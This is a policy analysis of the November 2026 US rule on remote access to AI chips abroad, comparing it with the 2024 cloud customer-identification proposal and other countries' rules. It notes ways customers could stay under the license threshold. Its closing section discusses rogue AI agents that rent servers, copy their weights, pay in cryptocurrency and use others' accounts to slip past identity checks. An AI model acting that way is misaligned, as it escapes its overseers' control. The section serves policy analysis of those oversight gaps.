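Whether a rental crosses the threshold depends on which chips and customers count together. In the examples below, everyone involved knows who the customers are, and no customer is running an exempt recommendation system.

| Customers and location | H200s | TPP | License needed under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Beijing company in a Malaysian hall | 700 | 11.1 million | No |
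| The same company in the same hall | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The same company in two linked halls | 500 in each | 15.8 million together | Yes |
| The same company in two unconnected halls with different owners | 500 in each | 7.9 million in each | Apparently not |
| Ten unrelated Chinese companies in one hall | 100 each | 15.8 million together | Unclear |
| One Beijing company in a Virginia data center | 800 | 12.7 million | No |

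The ten unrelated companies are a hard case because the preamble uses both the singular and the plural. Its main description of the control refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, which suggests that each customer has its own allowance of 12 million. But the passages on later changes of use and on existing services refer to "companies", as does Morrison Foerster's summary. The word "aggregate" in the threshold doesn't settle the question, because in the license instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, aggregate TPP is the sum over the chips in an item.

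A separate allowance for each customer would fit the rule's purpose better, since ten unrelated customers with 100 chips each cannot pool them to train a large model. But one developer could easily evade the limit by signing up under ten company names. Until BIS clarifies the point, a careful operator will count the chips used by all its Chinese customers together.

The rule adds up chips across "linked" data centers. Morrison Foerster says sites are linked if they function as one system, pooling resources, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. A digital connection between them can be enough. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator with ten sites could therefore have a reason to run them less efficiently, or to cut the connections between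 them and keep fewer than 758 chips for Chinese customers at each one.

A customer could do something similar by renting from unrelated owners. A Beijing developer renting 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected halls would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold, without any single owner crossing it. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that splitting a job this way would be difficult because few providers were large enough to supply even a tenth of a frontier training run. That argument doesn't apply to a threshold of 758 chips, since many more companies can supply a block that small.

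Splitting the training of one model across distant sites slows it down unless the sites exchange data quickly. If the developer's own software joins the ten halls into one system, the halls might also become linked data centers without their owners' agreement. But the license requirement depends on knowledge, and the owners would rarely know about the link. Running a finished model is much easier to split, because separate copies can answer different users without communicating. BIS wants to control both the training and the running of advanced models, but the rule on linked sites is much better suited to training.

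### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 requires a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. An American supplier that delivers chips to a data center in Virginia does none of these things, and neither does the data center when it rents the chips to a company in Beijing. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section refers to "data centers, wherever located", which seems to include those in the United States.

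The phrase "wherever located" means that a foreign operator cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its country is a close US ally. A data center in Germany that rents 800 H200s to a Beijing company is covered on the same terms as one in Malaysia.

Oddly for a policy about Chinese access to American computing, the license requirement in section 744.24 depends on where the chips are. A Chinese company can rent chips in an American hyperscaler's Virginia data center without anyone needing a license under that section, though other limits still apply, such as sanctions and the control on US persons' support for weapons work. The hyperscaler does need a license to rent the company the same number of chips in Malaysia. No rule in force requires data centers in the United States to identify their foreign customers, though BIS may have thought these data centers easier to watch. The Remote Access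 Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce regulate data centers in the United States. In December, Nanos and colleagues listed it among upcoming legislation.

### What an operator must learn about a reseller's customers

The 2024 proposal did not make clear whether the identity checks extended past the first foreign reseller. Section 744.24 covers indirect access and sets no limit on the number of resellers in between. The owner of the Malaysian hall must therefore find out who gets access through its only customer, the wholesaler, even after establishing that the wholesaler is a Singapore company with Singapore owners.

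How much more the owner needs to know depends on how many chips Chinese companies could be using. Chinese companies can use 758 of the hall's 1,000 H200s without triggering the requirement. If the wholesaler can prove that a Malaysian bank uses 300, the other 700 cannot cross the threshold, whoever rents them. The unidentified customer at the end of the chain, with 64 chips, could then be a Chinese company without triggering this section's requirement. If the wholesaler will not disclose any of its customers, the owner cannot rule out that Chinese companies use nearly all the chips.

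An owner that doesn't know who its users are is not automatically in violation, because the license requirement depends on knowledge, though BIS can infer knowledge from willful avoidance. An owner that demanded customer lists and received convincing false ones would have a good defense, but one that leased out the whole hall on condition that nobody mention the users would not. Most owners will be between these extremes. The guidance of May 2025 already treats it as a red flag if a data center cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

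The Bureau of Industry and Security also writes that data centers and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". This includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is broader than the license test. For example, if a Chinese investor holds 15 percent of a Singapore startup, the startup has no Chinese parent and its rentals do not count toward the threshold, but the operator is apparently still supposed to find the investor. The summary of the rule does not make clear whether an operator that asks its customers nothing commits a violation if they all turn out to be Malaysian.

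Owners will have to get the information through contracts. A sensible lease would require the wholesaler to report how many chips each customer uses and where the customer's ultimate parent is located, to update the figures whenever they change, and to impose the same term on its own resellers. The updates matter because a Chinese customer that expands from 700 chips to 800 can create a new license requirement that day. An owner that rents directly to the customer can see the expansion in its billing system, but one that rents through a wholesaler will see no change if the hall was already fully leased.

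Responsibility can also fall on a company further down the chain. If the wholesaler reassigns 800 chips from Malaysian customers to a Beijing company without telling the owner, the wholesaler may be the "other party making the transfer", although it owns no chips. Export control law gives BIS jurisdiction over a foreign company that does this, which IEEPA mostly did not. But BIS would first have to learn about the reassignment, and perhaps only the resellers would know of it.

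Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule binds foreign owners directly, but it does far less to identify small users. The proposal would have required identity checks before a foreigner could rent even one virtual server. Section 744.24 requires only enough information to establish who is using a large block of chips, so it would do little to help trace a hacker who rented a server for a few days.

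### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products, posts or videos for each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Shenzhen clothing retailer could therefore rent 900 H200s in Malaysia to improve its recommendations without anyone needing a license.

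Unlike the threshold, which depends only on the number of chips, the exception depends on what the customer does with them. An operator that cannot see its customers' code will struggle to apply it, because the chips that train a recommendation system can also train a language model. The operator could ask for a written declaration and compare it with power use and network traffic, as Heim and colleagues had proposed, but this evidence may not be conclusive. If the retailer began using its 900 chips for a language model, the operator would need a license to continue only if it knew about the change.

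Mixed use raises another difficulty. The retailer might rent 1,000 chips, using 400 for recommendations and 600 for a chatbot. BIS exempted the systems, not the companies that run them, so presumably only the 600 count, which puts the retailer below the threshold. If so, customers would have an incentive to label as much of their work as possible "recommendation."

### Existing customers and the dispute over past deployments

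Some data centers were already renting out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that want to continue must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A separate grace period covers some shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that these can be completed until 21 December 2026.

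The stated penalty for missing the February deadline is unusually mild. An operator risks losing future chip supplies, whereas a company that breaks the EAR normally risks fines and criminal charges. BIS may have chosen the milder threat because its legal position is weaker here. If the chips were already installed and the Beijing company was already using them, nobody exported or transferred anything on 19 November. Losing future supplies is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs.

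The rule also contains claims about whether such deployments were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable" and advises data center and cloud companies to assess their exposure to enforcement. If BIS treated earlier deployments as violations, an operator that got a license by February could still face penalties for them.

Operators have a good argument that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. The law firm Wiley reaches that conclusion in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 support it, as does the policy statement of May 2025, which required a license for training a Chinese company's model only when someone also knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS would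 also have had little need to add a section to the EAR to control ordinary rentals if existing sections already did so.

BIS probably has its strongest case against data halls built for a single Chinese tenant. Since 2023, companies have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any business with a Chinese parent, wherever that business is located, and the preamble describes that requirement as covering chips "for" such a business. If a tenant chose the machines, took the whole building and controlled who entered it, BIS could argue that the tenant was the real recipient and the nominal owner a front. That argument depends on the facts of each deployment, and it is much weaker against a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to a mix of customers that included Chinese ones.

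### Five more countries and the American exclusion

The second main part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customers are. BIS says the five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up somewhere else. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

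The requirement does not apply when the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Stan reports that this exclusion depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says the company shipping or transferring the chips must file. The exclusion lifts only the new country requirement, so an American hyperscaler can receive chips in Malaysia without a license but still needs one under section 744.24 if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to a Beijing company.

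For the owner of the Malaysian hall, this may be a bigger change than the control on remote access. If it wants another 100 H200s for Malaysian hospitals, its supplier now has to apply for a license, while an American competitor next door can take delivery as before. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The new rule is therefore harder on small buyers in these five countries than the Diffusion Rule would have been, but easier on buyers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland, which no longer have a national cap in the regulations.

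Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. It also asks how much new licenses would achieve that better enforcement of the old controls would not. Both complaints are reasonable, especially about Brazil, which is far from the Southeast Asian trade that prompted most of the concern. The article also argues that being a hub for electronics or data centers does not prove that a country tolerates diversion. That is true, but BIS claimed only that the risk was high, and Singapore's role as a regional distributor could create such a risk through no fault of its government.

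Smugglers and Chinese tenants could respond by moving to a sixth country. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The possible responses it lists include import restrictions, new license requirements and Entity List designations for the companies involved. Import restrictions go well beyond the usual tools of export control. The threat of them might persuade a government to inspect its data centers more closely, but imposing them would also penalize exporters who have nothing to do with chips.

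### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule was still in the EAR, though unenforced, when CustomsMobile checked its copy of the license instructions on 26 August 2026. Under those instructions, applicants were to file separately for each country with a TPP allocation. The new rule replaces the worldwide license requirement with the older one, which applies to three groups of countries that include China, Russia and Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates. It also removes several license exceptions and the control on model weights.

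Because the control on model weights has ended, a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips abroad, whether under a license or below the threshold, can generally copy the weights to China.

BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, the most important part of the Diffusion Rule to survive. This provision lets the Diffusion Rule's replacement apply nearly everywhere. Without it, section 744.24 would have had a serious gap, because a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia might not have come under the EAR at all.

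The November rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip. This affects who can have such chips made, but it puts no duty on companies that rent them out.

### Early reactions and effects

Representative Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". He added that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. However, the January 2026 policy, as set out in the Federal Register (2026), allows licensed sales of chips such as the H200 to China, provided that the maker ships no more than half as much of a product there as it ships to US customers. Newer and faster chips remain under tighter control, but Chinese companies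 may also apply to rent large blocks of chips abroad, through the companies renting them out.

The rule first affected suppliers and lenders. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had its partners stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and banks suspended related loans. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The count came only two weeks after the rule took effect, and it combines contracts that may resume once BIS grants licenses with others that are lost for good. It also doesn't measure how much computing Chinese developers have lost.

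SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. That would fit the way the rule counts chips, since a finished model can run in many small, unconnected blocks. It would also put more pressure on the physical controls, because training in China requires chips there. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached the country. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s, or 1,400 times the number that a foreign hall can rent to a Chinese company without a license.

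## Which providers each mandate leaves outside

Two companies can rent the same chips to the same customer and have different duties under US law. The 2024 proposal applied to providers based on their nationality, while the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule apply based on the chips and their location.

In the table below, "covered" means that the rule requires, or would have required, a provider to find out about its customers or limit what they can rent. Commerce never finalized the 2024 proposal, and BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The threshold in the last column is 12 million TPP (about 758 H200s), the most that a data center can rent to companies from China and other D:5 countries without anyone needing a license.

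| Provider | 2024 proposal | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US clouds | Covered. Any US person offering IaaS was a provider. | Partly covered. Conditions came with chips shipped abroad. Sites in the United States had few duties unless the company sought universal approval. | Partly covered. Only chips abroad count. |
| Their foreign subsidiaries | Mostly not covered. They had duties only if they resold American capacity. | Mostly covered. New chips needed a license or an exception, usually with conditions. | Covered above the threshold. |
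| US specialist GPU clouds | Covered, like the large clouds. | Partly covered. A company with no sites abroad had little to consider beyond the red flag on training. | Partly covered. Only chips abroad count. |
| Foreign clouds using US-designed chips | Mostly not covered, unless they resold American capacity or had offices in the United States. | Partly covered. Duties depended on the country and the size of the order, and older chips carried none. | Covered above the threshold, except for chips in the United States. |
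| Foreign clouds using Chinese chips | Mostly not covered. The make of chip was irrelevant. | Partly covered. Only new shipments of chips made with certain US technology counted. | Partly covered. Only chips made with certain US technology count. |
| Colocation sites | Not covered. The landlord rents out space, not computing power. | Partly covered. Tenants needed permission for their chips, and landlords might have owed BIS assurances. | Partly covered. The duty falls mainly on the tenant, but a landlord might count as the operator. |
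| GPU marketplaces | Partly covered. An American website was probably a provider, and a foreign one usually was not. | Mostly not covered. Many of the machines use gaming chips, which had their own exception. | Mostly not covered. Scattered machines rarely reach the threshold. |
| Small hosts | Covered if American, however small. | Mostly not covered. A host could import about 1,700 H100s a year with no conditions on cloud training. | Mostly not covered. Few have enough chips to reach the threshold. |

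### Nationality in 2024, chips afterwards

Suppose a Beijing company wants to rent 800 H200s. If it rents them from an American cloud provider in Virginia, the 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify the company and its beneficial owners, while the November 2026 rule requires nothing. If it rents them from a Malaysian company in Malaysia, the 2024 proposal would not have applied, but the November 2026 rule requires a license.

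The two rules would therefore complement each other fairly well if Commerce revived the first one. The identity checks would have made providers keep a record of the customer's name, which an investigator could later request, whereas a license application goes to the government before the rental begins, and the government can refuse it.

The rules leave out different providers because some rest on IEEPA, which covers people and companies, and others on export control law, which covers items. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as computing power "based on U.S. technology located in foreign data centers". No rule applies to a company simply because it rents out computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would not change that, since it covers remote use of controlled items.

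Specialist clouds show how arbitrary the nationality test could be. CoreWeave and Lambda are American, so the 2024 proposal would have treated them like Amazon. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, based in London, sell much the same service but would have had duties only if they resold American capacity or operated through an American company or office. The chip rules treat all four companies more alike.

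An American cloud provider could have taken its European servers and customers outside the 2024 proposal by moving them into a foreign subsidiary, which the proposal excluded. Shared ownership would have been harder to classify, because the proposal covered products "owned by any United States person" but set no minimum share. Technology companies sometimes own data centers jointly with developers or outside investors, according to the research group Epoch AI's *FAQ* on who owns AI chips. If an American cloud provider and a Norwegian investor each owned half of a company in Oslo, it would have been unclear whether the company's servers were an American product.

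Under the November rule, an American cloud provider can keep a large Chinese customer without applying for a license by serving it from chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia. This does not reduce the customer's access to computing power, and that access was the reason for the rule.

### Clouds that use Chinese chips

A foreign cloud that buys chips from a Chinese designer may still fall under the chip rules. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a chip designed and made in China if the factory relies on certain American equipment. A Malaysian cloud that rents more than 12 million TPP of such chips to a Beijing company may therefore need a license, even if it has never bought anything from an American company.

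BIS would find this hard to enforce. Its most useful threat against a foreign data center is to cut off the supply of American chips, which would have little effect on a company that buys from Huawei. BIS could still put the company on the Entity List or act on its May 2025 warning about Huawei's chips. The chip rules would not cover a chip made entirely without controlled American technology.

Few clouds outside China seem to be in this position so far. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells its AI chips mostly in mainland China. The gap would matter more if Huawei exported them in large numbers, and tighter rules on American chips give foreign clouds a reason to buy Huawei's.

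For Chinese cloud providers operating in China, the "rigorous" KYC procedures in the January 2026 policy, as set out in the Federal Register, apply only to licensed chips such as the H200. The policy does not require these providers to use the procedures for their Huawei chips, even when both kinds of chip are in the same building.

### Colocation sites and marketplaces

A colocation landlord does not rent out computing power, so the 2024 proposal would not have required it to identify its tenants. A tenant that was a US person and rented out its machines would have counted as a provider.

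The November rule is less clear about colocation landlords, because it can require a data center's operator to get a license when the use of the chips changes, and a landlord operates a data center in the ordinary sense. But the landlord does not decide who uses the tenant's chips and may have no way to find out, so it makes more sense to hold the tenant responsible.

Counting the chips in a shared building raises a further difficulty. Suppose five tenants in one Malaysian building each rent 200 H200s to the same Beijing company. Each tenant supplies about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they supply 15.8 million:

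5 × 200 × 15,824 = 15,824,000

If "data center" means the whole building, the company has passed the threshold. Yet each tenant knows only about its own 200 chips, and the landlord may not know that the Beijing company is there. Because the license requirement depends on knowledge, probably none of the six has broken the rule. A single building would also suit the customer better than five distant halls, since the machines could exchange data faster.

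The 2024 proposal's definitions did not mention GPU marketplaces, which left unclear who counted as the provider. Suppose an American website such as Vast.ai lists a gaming computer in Ohio, and a student in Cairo rents it. If the website offers the machine as its own product, it would be a US provider and would have to identify the student. If it only introduces the two sides, the computer's owner might be the provider instead. The proposal had no exemption for small hosts, so an owner who counted as the provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program and an annual certification for one home computer.

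Commerce would surely have preferred to regulate the website, which signs up the users and takes their money. The definition of a customer supports that reading, because the student's account is with the website. But if the website also lists a computer that a Polish student owns in Warsaw, no US person owns that hardware and nobody operates it in the United States. Commerce would then have had to argue that the website's own service was the American product, as it did for resellers' accounts.

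The November rule hardly affects a marketplace made up of private machines. The stricter chip controls generally begin at a TPP of 4,800. At exactly that speed, it takes 2,500 chips to reach the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500

No one renting out graphics chips from home has 2,500 of them. The marketplace's software might connect many small sites, but separate machines listed on the same website probably do not fit Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers. The rule would apply in the usual way if a foreign company listed a hall of 800 H200s on the website and a Beijing company rented all of them.

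### How much computing power is outside

Ownership figures roughly indicate the size of these gaps. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not some smaller makers, and converts each chip into H100 equivalents based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

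Many kinds of owner hold the remaining 29 percent, and Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. Specialist clouds are probably the most important group after the hyperscalers. The largest is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 600,000 H100s, 600 times as many chips as the Malaysian hall in the earlier examples. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens more. The 29 percent also includes Chinese companies, the AI developer xAI, businesses that buy chips for their own use, and scientific laboratories.

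Judging by these figures, the 2024 proposal would have left out a fairly small share of AI chips. American companies own the 71 percent, and several other large owners, such as CoreWeave, are also American. If every American company held its chips directly, the share outside the proposal would have been well under 29 percent. It would have been larger if American companies held many of their chips through foreign subsidiaries, which Epoch AI's figures do not separate from their parents.

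"Sovereign AI" projects, which were mostly left outside, are growing quickly. Governments outside the United States support these projects to have computing power at home. They made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though some of that share overlaps with the specialist clouds. Epoch AI believes that companies, not governments, own most of the chips. Many of these companies are foreign clouds that the 2024 proposal would have missed but the chip rules can cover.

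The trend toward the hyperscalers is also less reassuring than it looks. Everyone else's share of computing power fell from 37 to 29 percent in less than two years, but total computing power had to grow by only 28 percent to offset that, and it almost certainly grew far more. Customers who want to avoid the largest American clouds therefore have more capacity to choose from than before.

The chip rules have a different gap. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most of the computing power that belongs to unlisted owners comes from Nvidia chips. Export law can follow those chips to Malaysia or Brazil, so few large foreign clouds are outside its reach. The biggest exclusion is the United States itself. Epoch AI has not broken down its ownership figures by country, but a simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. If the five largest companies kept two thirds of their chips in the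 United States, those chips alone would be about 47 percent of the world's AI computing power:

71 percent × 2/3 ≈ 47 percent

Much of that capacity is not available to rent. Meta has no cloud division, and Google uses many of its chips for its own models, search engine and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the rest. A Beijing company could therefore rent much less than the 47 percent in Virginia, but still probably far more than the few hundred chips it can rent from a Malaysian data center without a license.

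Shares of AI chips are a poor measure of how well a rule would stop hackers, who may need only one cheap server from almost any host. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that four large providers dominated the IaaS market but could not tell how many small ones there were. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its high estimate had fewer than 500 employees. The relevant measure is the number of foreign hosts that would have had no duty to identify their customers, and nobody seems to have counted them.

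### What providers ask without a mandate

Providers outside the rules may still identify their customers, because they want to be paid and must avoid dealing with people under sanctions. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers vary in how much information they ask for.

Commerce's view of these practices was inconsistent. In the preamble to the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that many American providers and their foreign resellers already collected the data it planned to require. For its low cost estimate, the bureau assumed that a fifth of the affected companies had already done the work needed to set up an identification program, but for its high estimate it assumed that all of them would have to change their procedures. The department also asked resellers whether they requested any identifying information, which suggests that it didn't know.

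A provider can have a completed form from every customer and still have no evidence that any of the answers are true.

Voluntary checks are probably most thorough for the largest customers. CoreWeave supplies computing power to OpenAI, and a provider would not sign a contract of that size with a customer it could not identify. But large companies resell computing power, as small hosts do. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some from specialist clouds and rents it to its own customers. The specialist clouds know they are dealing with Microsoft but may not know who is using the machines.

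### Customer identification in other countries

India has gone further than the United States. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual private servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services to register their customers. They must record:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
- who owns the customer
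- why the customer is hiring the service, and for how long
- the internet addresses the customer receives
- the email address, internet address and time of registration

Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in the American proposal. The directions also apply to domestic customers, so providers do not first have to work out which customers are foreign.

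The Indian directions apply to listed types of business, regardless of who designed the chips or how many a customer rents. The list includes data centers, which could cover the colocation landlords that the 2024 proposal left out. India can do little, however, about a host that has no servers, staff or customers there, and several VPN companies responded to the directions by removing their servers from the country. Cloud companies with large data centers would find it much harder to leave.

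China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also requires identification. Network operators may not provide certain services, including internet access and domain name registration, to users who do not give their real identities. Most rented servers come with an internet connection, so the duty probably covers ordinary cloud rentals in mainland China. It would not necessarily apply to a Chinese provider's data center in Singapore. The 2024 proposal would mostly not have covered that data center either, so the November rule is the main check on large rentals there.

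The European Union and the United Kingdom appear to have no general rule that cloud providers must identify their customers. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires companies that register domain names to collect and verify registrants' details. For cloud providers, it mainly covers the security of their own systems, as do the British rules. European providers must obey sanctions, which gives them a reason to check customers' names against sanctions lists, though not to examine every customer's documents.

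Governments have often made private companies collect or report information, but usually for a narrower purpose than identifying everyone who rents a server. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that China, the EU, the UK and the United States were all attempting to introduce reporting requirements for AI developers and computing providers. However, a developer's report about its own model does not show a cloud provider who is renting its machines. Heim and colleagues also noted that some governments make communications companies keep records of what customers do, and that cloud providers already have duties concerning personal data and images of child sexual abuse.

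Heim and colleagues argued that oversight of computing providers would work only if many countries adopted it, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with looser rules. They also said foreign governments might hesitate to buy from American cloud providers that report on their customers. India's rule solves neither problem. A customer who does not want to answer the questions it requires can rent in Germany. A customer can also avoid the American licensing requirement by renting 700 H200s in Malaysia.

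## What these rules could do about an AI system that rents its own computing power

Commerce wrote its cloud rules with foreign hackers and Chinese companies in mind. Another possible customer is an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself. An agent running outside its developer's control would need servers and might pay for them like anyone else. Some researchers want providers to check their customers partly because of such agents.

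### Rogue replication

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes agents that could obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when someone tries to shut them down. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation. The description draws on a 2024 analysis by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

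*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates agents that people release on purpose, much as they release computer worms, from agents that start copying themselves on their own. Customer checks could help investigators find someone who released an agent on purpose, since that person may also have opened its first account, but there may be nobody to find if the agent acted on its own.

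*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI models could not yet reliably get past the identity checks for renting computing power. The same report estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* estimated about every four. At those rates, the tasks agents can complete have become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months since the report, though task length is only an indirect guide to whether an agent could pass an identity check.

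### Whether checks on customers would matter

An agent that cannot break into other people's machines has to get its servers from a company, which can check who its customers are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists strong KYC, or proof that the customer is human, as one way to keep a rogue AI from spreading. It proposes these checks for cloud providers, online financial services and job platforms such as Upwork, since an agent needs money to rent servers.

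*The Closing Window* is more pessimistic, calling it "very likely" that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster nobody monitors. It says that stopping people from running the model could then become effectively impossible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also warns that an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could hold and spend money with nobody able to shut it down.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concedes much of this. In its hopeful case, the agent has reached only a few data centers, which authorities can find and switch off. It adds that finding the hardware might be impossible, and that an agent that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant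 resources before anyone detects it.

The two sides are partly discussing different cases. If thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model and want to run it, checks on cloud customers will not stop the ones who own chips. An agent with no human helpers is in a weaker position, because it has no hardware, no passport and perhaps little money. Checks would do the most good in its first days, when it depends on one or two accounts, but they would not keep it from using servers it had broken into.

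The alternatives are also much worse, so even a modest delay from identity checks would be worth having. *The Closing Window* cites a 2025 RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet.

### Who the customer is when nobody stands behind the account

Trump's 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks proposed in 2024, defines a person as an individual or an entity, and an entity as a partnership, corporation, trust, group or other organization. A foreign person is any person who is not a US person. Software fits none of these definitions, so an AI agent would be neither a foreign person nor a US person. Under a literal reading, a provider would have had no duty to verify it.

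In practice the provider would have seen only an application with a name on it. An applicant without convincing documents should have failed the 2024 proposal's "reasonable belief" test, whether it was a criminal or a program. The checks might therefore have stopped some AI agents, even though nobody designed the checks for that purpose.

The identity checks would have worked less well if the agent had used someone else's name or account. If it applied in the name of a real person who knew nothing about it, the provider's file would describe an innocent stranger. If a person knowingly opened the account for the agent, every detail in the file could be true, and the provider could complete the check correctly without learning what was using the server. An agent might also keep using an account that its developer or a customer had opened for it, in which case the provider would have done the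 check before anything went wrong.

Companies raise a similar problem. The proposal required a beneficial owner to be an individual, so it did not provide for "substantial control" by software. If an agent made all of a company's decisions and a hired director signed the forms, the provider would have recorded the director.

American accounts were an even larger gap, because the proposal exempted verified US persons from its record keeping. The exemption would have applied if an agent escaped from a company in California and kept using that company's cloud account, or if it used an American helper's account. Heim and colleagues wanted checks on Americans too, but only on the largest users.

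If a court did treat an agent as a person, the problem could get worse. Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so an agent running on a server in Virginia might have qualified for the same exemption.

### How few chips an agent needs

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that one open-weight model, meaning a model whose developer has published the weights, runs on two H100s at a cost of $5 to $8 an hour. That is about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. The two chips have a combined TPP of:

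2 × 15,824 = 31,648

A foreign data center could host several hundred copies before reaching the November 2026 rule's threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 31,648 ≈ 379

Even this overstates what the rule covers, because the threshold applies only to computing power for companies from China and other D:5 countries. An agent with no connection to such a company could rent any amount.

The 2023 order's reporting threshold is further away still. At 34 percent utilization, two H100s perform about 2.1 × 10^22 operations in a year:

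2 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.34 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^22

They would need about 4,700 years to reach 10^26 operations. The reporting duty would not have applied to them anyway, because it covered training, and an agent that rents servers to keep running is using an already trained model.

| Use or limit | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the open-weight model | 2 | 31,648 |
| One copy of a model that needs ten times as many chips | 20 | 316,480 |
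| Most that a foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license | 758 | 12 million |
| Yearly purchases without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 26.9 million |
| Enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days | 38,000 | 601 million |

A larger model would not change the picture much. If one copy needed 20 H100s, 37 copies would still fit under the November threshold.

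The 64 chips at the end of the Malaysian hosting chain could run 32 copies of the open-weight model, for roughly $160 to $256 an hour at the same prices. The November rule would not prompt the hall's owner to ask who was using the chips. The 2024 identity checks had no minimum size, but they would mostly have missed a foreign owner like this one.

### What investigators would have to work with

If Commerce had finalized those checks, American providers would hold payment details and access logs for their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues argued that such records link computing use to real people and companies, which helps investigators after an incident. If the customer were a rogue agent, the name on file might be worthless, so the payment details and access logs would matter more. For example, if the agent had used one cryptocurrency wallet to pay for servers at three providers, investigators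 who found the first server could ask other companies about the wallet. An IP address in the access logs might also lead them to another server the agent was using.

This would be slow, because investigators would usually need legal process for each provider's records, and the agent could move in the meantime. The records would have been more useful for working out how an agent had spread than for catching it as it spread.

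### Whether the government could order a cut-off

The special measures in the 2021 order apply to foreign persons and countries, so Commerce could not apply them to the agent itself. It could apply them to a foreign reseller that kept renting servers to the agent, if the reseller's American capacity had been used for "malicious cyber-enabled activities". The order defines these as unauthorized attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Breaking into hospital networks would meet that definition, but doing honest freelance work and spending the earnings on more servers would not, even if officials worried about what the agent might do later. Commerce also never issued the final rules it needs to use these measures.

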